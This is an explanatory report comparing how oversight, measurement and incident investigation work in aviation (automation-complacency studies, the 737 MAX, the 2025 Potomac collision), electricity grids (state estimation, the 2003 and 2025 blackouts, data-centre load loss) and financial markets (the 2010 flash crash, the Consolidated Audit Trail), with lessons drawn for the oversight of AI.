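Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. After years of automated flying, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls mostly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Manual flying practice alone may therefore not exercise the skills that fade most.

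### Experiments on attention and over-reliance

Norman Mackworth studied sustained attention in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and pressed a key whenever it took a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that.

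In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a computer monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when the computer missed a fault. Volunteers whose computer had constant reliability, whether high or low, caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, while those whose computer alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82 per cent. When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the missed faults in either case. The faults were therefore easy to see, and volunteers missed them because they stopped checking the gauges when they had other work to do.

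People can also perform worse with a computer's advice than without it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had the same gauges but no computer. When it gave a wrong recommendation, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

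Professional pilots make such errors too. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* cites error rates of around 55 per cent in simulator studies it does not name. The figure matches a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which airline pilots flew a simulator whose automation sometimes failed to carry out a command, such as a change of altitude. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. Mosier's group later found that crews of two did no better than pilots alone.

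These percentages don't apply directly to real flights. The simulated systems failed several times in a session, whereas a real autopilot may work for thousands of hours without a serious fault, which gives pilots even less reason to check it. But pilots also have much more to lose than students in a laboratory if they miss a fault.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* uses research of this kind to propose conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so, and their employer must give them time, training and clear responsibilities. The framework judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough. It also distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs and redesigns the system.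 Pilots provide real-time oversight, while flight-data analysts provide systemic oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* does not test the framework and acknowledges that the conditions for success are still poorly understood.

The World Economic Forum piece suggests that people who supervise AI should regularly practise working without it, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Doctors may need this practice as much as anyone.

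### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft didn't know about the change.

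On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. They reported airspeed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the stabiliser had moved by itself or that they had switched off its motor. Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

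Both crews should have seen a message that the two sensors disagreed. The message did not work on most of the fleet because a software error made it depend on an optional display. Boeing had found the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

The flight recorder had stored the readings of both sensors, so investigators could quickly make the comparison that MCAS had not made in flight. Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the next day the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

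On 10 March 2019 a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew switched off the motor, as the bulletin advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

By then, the FAA and Boeing knew how MCAS could fail, but they relied on pilots to stabilise the aircraft in a situation harder than Boeing had assumed. In its safety assessment, Boeing had expected pilots to counter the software within seconds, and its simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. Regulators grounded the fleet within days of the second crash, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors.

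### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter's route passed beneath the approach to runway 33. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot limit over the river's east bank would pass about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane.

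Several organisations already held records of close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The NTSB brought them together after the collision:

| Record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar tracks less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
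| Cockpit warnings of nearby traffic | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb, descend or level off | 2021 to 2024 | 78 |
| Close calls that airline pilots reported voluntarily | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Close calls in controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |

The 15,214 encounters include the 85 closest and amount to 1.6 per cent of 944,179 commercial flights to and from the airport. Most were not near-accidents. Controllers there routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of aeroplanes by sight, and radar does not record whether a pilot had the other aircraft in view. But the count shows how heavily the airport depended on pilots seeing one another, often at night.

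The airport looked safer than average on one widely used measure. Cockpit collision-avoidance systems there gave instructions to manoeuvre on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The systems give no such instructions below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms, and landing aeroplanes crossed the helicopter route below that height. They issue simpler traffic warnings lower down, but about half the airliners using the airport did not save them. More flights would have added records but left the same gap in low-altitude coverage.

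The FAA had radar data that did cover low altitudes. One of its programs flagged 874 encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025 for staff to review. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near collision, though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The FAA also had a dataset that nobody had used to check whether flights stayed within the altitude limit. It showed that about half of the flights on the stretch of route where the collision happened had exceeded the limit at some point.

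PSA could not see either dataset and found no heightened risk of collision. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or collect its helicopters' flight data for safety purposes. Its own reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

The airport's controllers had known about the danger for more than a decade. After a near collision in 2013 in almost the same place, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They also asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused, saying in part that "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground. The FAA's rules required it to review the route every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had.

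On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. The airliner's crew received a traffic warning 20 seconds before impact, but they had been trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. They saw the helicopter only about a second before impact. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer avoidance system that also gave instructions at lower altitudes would have reduced the risk of collision by more than 90 per cent.

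Radar covered the airspace well, and the NTSB published its full reconstruction in just under a year. But the people who first noticed the danger could not change the route, and officials with the authority to do so acted only after the crash. Detection lag is therefore hard to state as a single number, because it was short for the controllers and more than eleven years for the FAA as an organisation.

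### What AI shares with aviation

Airlines operate a few types of aircraft in large numbers, so every airline that flies the 737 can learn from a fault in one of them. Many companies likewise use the same AI model, and two copies of one version are more alike than two aircraft of different ages. But each company connects the model to its own data and tools, and the AI industry has no agreed minimum record comparable to the 88 readings on a flight recorder.

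Aircraft also change slowly enough for old records to stay useful. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, and by the end of 2023 aircraft of its generation had made more than 257 million flights. AI changes much faster. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the leading model's score rose from 39 per cent in late 2023 to roughly 94 per cent in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum piece. A long record of one model's mistakes may be little help in predicting the mistakes of its replacement.

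Airlines have unusually strong reasons to share what they know. A crash is impossible to hide, it kills the crew along with the passengers, and it frightens every airline's customers. A mistaken AI decision more often harms someone outside the company, who may never find out. Even in aviation, people began to report freely only after the law protected them. AI companies could adopt similar protections, but these help only if the organisations that create the risk take part, and the Army did not.

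AI also has no established counterpart to the NTSB, although several proposals would create one. Such an agency would still depend on others to act on its recommendations. Before the collision, the NTSB had urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the broadcast positions of other aircraft, but the FAA had not required it.

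## Electricity grids: measured states and unmeasured loads

Every few minutes, grid control rooms combine many organisations' measurements into one account of the whole system, which nobody did for the airspace around Reagan National until after the collision. Software estimates the condition of the transmission network (the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances), then tests whether the network would survive the loss of any single part. Operators need this because generation must match consumption from second to second, and when a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines.

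### How operators calculate the state of a grid

Fred Schweppe of MIT introduced state estimation, a way to calculate a grid's state, in 1970. The state consists of the size and phase angle of the alternating voltage at every node. The phase angle describes how early or late the voltage peaks. Power flows from nodes where the voltage peaks earlier to nodes where it peaks later, roughly in proportion to the difference. Operators who know the state can therefore calculate the flow on every line, including lines without a meter.

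Suppose a power station at A supplies 30 MW to town B and 120 MW to town C, and three identical lines join A to B, B to C and A to C. The software starts with a network model that lists these lines. If we ignore differences in the size of the voltage and measure voltage angles relative to A, the only unknowns are the angles at B and C. Meters on all three lines give three equations for these two unknowns, so the readings can be checked against each other. Because the lines are identical and the difference in angle between A and C is the same by either route, the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C.

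| Line | Actual flow (MW) | Meter reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| B to C | 30 | 32 | 31 |
| A to C | 90 | 90 | 91 |

The readings on the route through B add up to 93 MW, but the direct line's meter shows 90. The software finds the flows that satisfy the model with the smallest sum of squared corrections, giving more weight to more accurate meters. These three meters are equally accurate, so the best fit changes each reading by 1 MW.

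The software then looks for bad data. If the meter on A–C sticks at 190 MW, the gap of 97 MW reveals an error, but a fault in any of the three meters could explain it. A fourth meter, on the power station's output, makes it possible to identify the faulty one. If it reads 151 MW, the remaining three readings agree to within 3 MW only when the software discards the one from A–C.

If there is no fourth meter and the meter on A–C fails, operators can still calculate that flow from the other two readings, but they have no other reading to check it against. If the meter on B–C also fails, part of the network becomes unobservable. A reading of 60 MW on A–B fits a demand of 30 MW in B and 120 MW in C, but it also fits 60 MW in each. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, which is Kalman's rank condition applied to a single moment. Control rooms often fill such gaps with demand figures from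 similar days, which keeps the software running but makes its results depend on the assumption that demand has followed the same pattern.

Once operators have an estimate, the software simulates the loss of each line, transformer and generator in turn and recalculates the flows. If A–C failed, all 150 MW from the power station would have to flow through A–B. If A–B can carry only 100 MW, the grid is already insecure, even though A–B now carries 60 MW and no meter shows anything unusual. Operators should act before anything fails, for example by starting a generator in C.

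All of this depends on a correct network model. If A–C trips and nobody updates the model, the meters read 150, 120 and 0 MW, but according to the model A–C should be carrying 270 MW. The software then cannot find a good fit even though every meter is accurate.

### 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a failure of this kind at MISO, the organisation that oversaw grid reliability in much of the American Midwest. Shortly after noon, its state estimator stopped giving usable results because the model did not show that a line in Indiana was out of service. An analyst turned off the timer that ran the software every five minutes, corrected the model, and went to lunch without turning the timer back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then another line had tripped without the model showing it, so the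 calculation failed again. MISO did not have the software fully working until 16:04.

Meanwhile, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied the Cleveland area, had stalled at 14:14. The operators got no warning of this and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The company's computer staff learned that servers had failed and restarted them by 15:08, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

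FirstEnergy received the missing information by telephone. At 14:27 a line it shared with a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, tripped and reconnected. The neighbour called to ask about the trip, and FirstEnergy's operators said they had seen no alarm. The neighbour called again at 15:19, after its staff had confirmed the trip at the site, and got the same answer.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the main lines into the Cleveland area touched overgrown trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its rated load. More calls came in from MISO and power plants. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the alarms failed, a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that people were reporting trips and nothing on the screens was updating.

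MISO's software had been working again for only two minutes when another line, Sammis–Star, failed just before 16:06. Its loss set off a cascade that blacked out about 50 million people in the United States and Canada within minutes. The Task Force calculated that operators could have prevented the cascade by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line failed.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to the alarm software or the trees. The record supports this. FirstEnergy had its own software for testing what would happen if a line were lost but did not use it that afternoon, and its operators discounted outsiders' reports because their own screens showed no alarm.

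### Sensors with a common clock

The Task Force's investigators took about seven and a half months to complete their final report. Many recorders' clocks were not synchronised, so the investigators had to work out the order of thousands of events piece by piece. They recommended wider use of recorders with synchronised clocks.

Ordinary grid telemetry arrives every few seconds, while a phasor measurement unit typically reports voltage and phase angle 30 or 60 times a second. It uses GPS satellites to time its measurements. In the example above, units at A, B and C would measure the two unknown angles directly, so the software would no longer have to infer them. US stimulus funding in 2009 helped utilities buy these units, and the number connected to control centres in North America grew from fewer than 200 to well over 1,000 by the mid-2010s.

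The units let operators see oscillations that slower telemetry misses, but the source can still be hard to find. In January 2019 a faulty control signal made the output of a steam turbine in Florida swing by about 200 MW every four seconds. Sensors detected the oscillation as far away as New England. Many grid operators saw it and assumed the cause was local. It ended after 18 minutes, when the plant's staff took the turbine out of service.

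### The Iberian blackout

Spanish operators also saw oscillations on 28 April 2025, about half an hour before Spain and Portugal lost all their power. They reduced exports to France and connected more lines. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

Operators keep voltage down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed an amount tied to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than operators expected, and staff had to switch on other absorbing equipment by hand. When a generator disconnected to prevent damage from high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

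ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout, including the oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid loss of generators. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. A state estimator that ran every five minutes, as MISO's did in 2003, would have had less than a one-in-three chance of running during those 90 seconds. The grid was too tightly coupled for people to intervene once the cascade had started, so they would have needed to recognise the danger beforehand.

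Grid operators could not see part of that danger. In the last minute before the first large loss of generation, demand on Spain's local networks seemed to rise by about 317 MW. The investigators could not tell how much of this was extra consumption and how much was rooftop solar switching off, because transmission meters measure only consumption minus rooftop solar output. Then a transformer tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation near Granada. The voltage was too high on the power plants' side of the transformer but within limits on the transmission side, which grid operators watch.

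World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* says that many small solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, also tripped on high voltage. The investigators learned this from data that manufacturers gave them.

ENTSO-E was assembling an expert panel within a week of the blackout, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the EU's energy regulators. The panel published its factual report on 3 October 2025, after just over five months, and its final report on 20 March 2026, after almost eleven. The investigation took longer than the North American one, despite two decades of improvements in recorders. The two investigations differed in scope, but part of the reason may be that thousands of small generators now matter and nobody keeps all their records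 in one place.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

A data centre's protective equipment monitors the incoming voltage and can switch the site from the grid to batteries and backup generators within seconds if the voltage looks abnormal. The grid's meters record how much power the site draws, but not the settings that determine when it switches. Two sites that each draw 100 MW therefore produce identical readings, even if one would stay connected through a fault and the other would disconnect. Standard tests of what happens when a line fails assume that customers stay connected.

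On 22 July 2026 this assumption failed in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the sequence of events and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. At 07:56:09 a 230-kilovolt line failed after part of a conductor pulled loose, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a connection overheat. Protective equipment cleared the fault within a twentieth of a second, then tried several times to restore the line, as designed.

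Dominion received alarms about abnormal voltage six seconds after the line first opened. Eighteen seconds after that, it recorded the loss of 2,970 MW of load as data centres switched to backup power. This loss raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW disconnected. In all, demand fell by about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 per cent of the total for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM's operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the customers reconnected within half an hour. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability.

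Detection therefore took only seconds, and faster alarms would have made little difference. The operators had not forecast that a routine fault would make so many customers disconnect. They had reason to expect such an event, because about 1,500 MW of load had disconnected in the same area in July 2024 and again in February 2025. NERC's investigation of the 2024 event found that some data centres' equipment counted voltage dips and switched to backup power after three dips within a minute. Repeated attempts to restore a damaged line had produced six dips in 82 seconds.

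The timing of the 2026 event is still unclear. Dominion's timeline puts the second wave of departures at 07:57:40, but PJM's readings show that almost the whole drop had occurred by 07:56:45. This may be because the two organisations collect readings at different intervals.

These events involved data centres of all kinds, so they are not evidence about AI in particular. AI training adds its own difficulty because thousands of chips work in step and can raise and lower their power use together. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* cites a paper by scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, who warned that such swings could physically damage grid equipment. The article also reports that data-centre operators typically do not have to share data about these swings.

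### What the new rules require

An April 2026 draft of an alert from NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted these losses of load. The final version, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), issued on 4 May, reported that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers. It set out seven "essential actions", which, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*, include detailed modelling of the sites and high-resolution recording of faults. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that companies had to answer 33 questions about the actions but, despite the name, face no penalty for not taking them.

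Enforceable rules are being developed. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks*, 2026). The drafts in NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) cover three areas that directly affect observability: data for modelling the sites, operational data and communications, and disturbance monitoring. The drafts had passed their final ballot by mid-October, and Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

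The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Forty sites of 49 MW each could therefore draw 1,960 MW together, more load than left the grid in 2024, and none would have to register.

The first standards also set no minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. NERC (2026) explained in August that it had focused on procedures and left out technical details that were still changing or might vary by region. It expects to add ride-through rules in 2027. Some grid operators are moving sooner. *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026) reports that Texas is already putting mandatory ride-through rules into effect. PJM (2026) proposed requirements for new and existing sites in September.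 It filed ride-through provisions with FERC on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

PJM has also opened a registry in which utilities must list their largest customers, Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports. The registry helps PJM find the sites, but operators cannot tell from a site's location when it will disconnect.

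### AI in the control room

Grid operators routinely use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Sunshine forecasts also help them estimate the output of rooftop panels that they do not meter. Programs that recommend or take control actions have mostly been used in trials. Since 2019, the French transmission operator RTE has run contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs try to keep a simulated grid working by switching lines and adjusting generators. Some programs have done this well, but a simulation includes customers disconnecting only if somebody has programmed that behavior.

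In 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI tool that reads equipment outage reports, which staff had previously read by hand. Genie could help prevent the kind of error that disabled MISO's state estimator, where information about an outage existed but had not reached the model. It would not have helped PJM in July 2026 unless someone had first reported the data centres' settings.

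### Whether measurement caught up

Measurement of the transmission network caught up after 2003. A 2005 US law led to mandatory reliability standards, with penalties from 2007, and the synchronised sensors followed over the next decade. But by then, much of the new risk came from equipment at the edges of the grid. In August 2016, a wildfire caused faults on power lines in California, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped even though protective equipment had cleared the faults normally. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for solar and wind generators to stay connected during faults. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, now sees the same problem among data centres.

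It is too early to judge Spain and Portugal, because the panel made its final recommendations only in March 2026. Measurement of data centres has fallen behind. If ride-through standards arrive in 2027, that will be about three years after the first large event in Virginia, and the load that disconnected at once had already more than doubled by the second year. The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* reports a NERC forecast that US summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of new data centres.

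This gap should be easier to close than the one in Spain, where the unseen equipment sits on thousands of roofs. A few hundred large companies and their contractors chose the settings that make data centres disconnect, and can look them up. If the owners had to report those settings and somebody tested whether the reports were right, operators could include these disconnections in the calculations they already run. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, argues that requirements must be in place before a site connects. Dominion's two largest clusters of data centres can already draw more than 6,000 MW together.

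## Financial markets: what regulators can and cannot see

On 6 May 2010, US share prices had already fallen about 4 per cent when they dropped a further 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the second loss almost as quickly. The event, now called the flash crash, temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Anyone watching prices saw it at once, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, needed almost five months to publish an explanation.

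Their joint report of 30 September 2010 begins in the futures market. At 14:32 a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster just as other buyers were disappearing.

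At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By then the fall had spread to shares. Many automated trading firms had stopped making serious offers, so more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

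### Disputes over the cause

Gensler (2023), who headed the CFTC during the crash and later the SEC, recalled that regulators then had no consolidated order data readily available. Some exchanges kept audit trails, but these differed in scope, format and accuracy. Records of the futures market were better, because one exchange handled all E-Mini trading and could identify the account behind each trade, yet much of the later dispute has been about that market.

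The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected within a day that the selling program made up only 1.3 per cent of E-Mini volume on the day of the crash and sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising again. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) concluded from account-level data that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made prices more volatile. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen (2019) gave a larger role to the traders who normally keep futures and share prices in line, and found evidence that the market became fragile when those traders stopped doing so.

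Researchers also disagree about whether there was a warning. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) reported that a measure based on the imbalance between buying and selling had risen in the hours before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko (2014) recalculated it and found that it peaked only after the crash.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders think many people wanted to sell. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing. The joint report had not mentioned it, but an outside trader had noticed the pattern in the day's order data and reported it to the CFTC. Sarao had switched his program off by 14:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and it remains unclear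 how much he contributed to the crash.

Order records can show who did what and when, but not what prices would have done without a particular seller. Better records may therefore shorten an investigation and still leave people disagreeing about the cause.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders in US shares and listed options. It shows which broker first received each order, any rerouting, change or cancellation, and any resulting trade. Before then, regulators had relied partly on "blue sheets", questionnaires that they sent to brokers, first on blue paper and later electronically. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining such sources as slow and prone to error.

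The SEC required the new system in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for it in 2016. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, judged the data reliable enough to retire its older audit trail in September 2021. The exchanges reported that the whole system was in place in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

In 2016 the planners expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. The system took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times the original figure. Options account for much of the extra activity. US options markets produced about 8.8 billion quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and about 244 billion a day by March 2025. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, or less than $2 for every million events at 2024 volumes. After cuts, the 2026 budget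 is about $156 million.

The audit trail is a major improvement for investigators. The SEC calls it the only source of order-level data across markets, and CNA reports that the agency has used it to prosecute an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which a trader profits from advance knowledge of other people's orders. But the trail does not include futures, so it would not contain the E-Mini orders that begin the official account of the flash crash. To reconstruct a similar crash, the SEC would still have to combine its data with the CFTC's.

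Regulators also cannot use the audit trail to monitor trading in real time. Under the 2016 plan, brokers report by 8 a.m. the next trading day, and regulators receive corrected and linked data on the fifth trading day. Brokers' clocks may be off by up to 50 milliseconds, so investigators cannot always tell which of two brokers' orders came first if the recorded times are less than a tenth of a second apart, an interval in which a high-frequency trader can act many times.

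The trail also now contains less information about who is trading. Critics objected to the government collecting investors' personal data. Between 2020 and 2026, the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting names, addresses and similar details, and delete those they already held. To learn who is behind an account, regulators go back to the blue-sheet system or ask the broker. The change protects investors' privacy but adds a step to investigations.

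On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the consolidated audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information to the agency, which would pay for the system with money from Congress (SEC, 2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Reporting continues in the meantime. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

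The proposal follows a long argument over who should pay. In 2025 a federal court threw out the previous funding arrangement after the trading firm Citadel Securities and others challenged it. Investors will probably still bear some of the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which are likely to pass them on (National Law Review, *Letting the CAT in*). The proposal would also require brokers and exchanges to have written error-correction procedures and to review them every year.

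### Why complete records can miss systemic risk

The audit trail tracks orders, but a financial crisis often spreads through debts. Suppose firm B has capital of 8, meaning that its assets exceed its debts by 8, and firm A owes it 10. If A fails and repays nothing, B loses 10 and fails too, but if A repays 30 per cent, B loses 7 and survives with capital of 1. At a repayment of 20 per cent, B's loss equals its capital.

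A regulator could have perfect records of both firms and still not know which of these will happen, because B's recovery depends on how much A's assets sell for after A fails. If those assets are worth 3 and B is the only creditor, B recovers 30 per cent. If other firms are selling similar assets at the same time and the price halves, B recovers 15 per cent and fails. The contract between A and B is the same in both cases, and the other sellers may have no contract with either firm.

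Firms can also owe one another money in loops. In 2001 Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe showed how to calculate who can pay in such a network. Each firm pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has. Since what it has includes payments from the others, the calculation must solve for all the payments at once. It also requires the amount each firm owes every other firm, which for 100 firms means 9,900 possible debts.

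Regulators often know only how much each bank has lent to and borrowed from other banks in total, much like the regulator who saw only two firms' combined losses. They can fill the gap by assuming that banks spread their lending as evenly as possible. Paolo Mistrulli (2011) tested this assumption against the actual loans between each pair of Italian banks. It usually understated the severity of contagion, though in some conditions it overstated it.

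Stefano Battiston, Guido Caldarelli and colleagues modeled a network of banks in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (2016). The banks have contracts with one another and hold outside assets that can lose value, so each bank's probability of default depends on the others'. The researchers found that small errors in a regulator's knowledge of the contracts can cause large errors in the estimated probability that banks fail together. They concluded that complexity itself can make regulators less able to limit systemic risk.

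A simple calculation shows how feedback enlarges an error. Suppose that each dollar of losses makes firms lose another 90 cents on their claims against one another, which then causes them to lose another 81 cents, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.90), or $10. If the true figure is 95 cents, the total is $20, so an error of five cents makes the estimate half what it should be. If firms depend on one another less and pass on only 50 cents, the same error changes the total from $2.00 to $2.22. Regulators therefore need the most accurate data when the network is most fragile. However, Battiston and colleagues' result comes from a model and doesn't show how large the errors are in any particular country.

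The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 shows how this can happen even when each lender has good records. Archegos, a private investment firm, used swaps with several banks to make very large bets on a few companies' shares. Under these contracts, Archegos took the gains and losses while the banks usually held the shares, so its name did not appear among the shareholders. Each bank knew its own dealings with Archegos but not how much Archegos had bet on the same shares through other banks, and Archegos misled some of them about this. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

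### What regulators know about firms' use of AI

Two firms that use the same AI model may react to news in the same way even if neither owes the other anything. A map of debts between firms would not show this connection, so regulators have to ask firms which models they use.

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of the board's members, mostly regulators and central banks in large economies. The survey received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption. Few collected data on whether AI makes firms trade alike, for example by looking for patterns in AI-driven decisions or for correlated market movements. Most of the adoption data came from occasional surveys that firms could decline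 to answer, and the authorities did not agree on what counts as AI.

A later survey seems to contradict this. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 130 central banks and other financial regulators, and hundreds of firms. Only 24 per cent of the regulators collect data on the industry's AI adoption, and 43 per cent have no plans to start within two years, according to Devdiscourse's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

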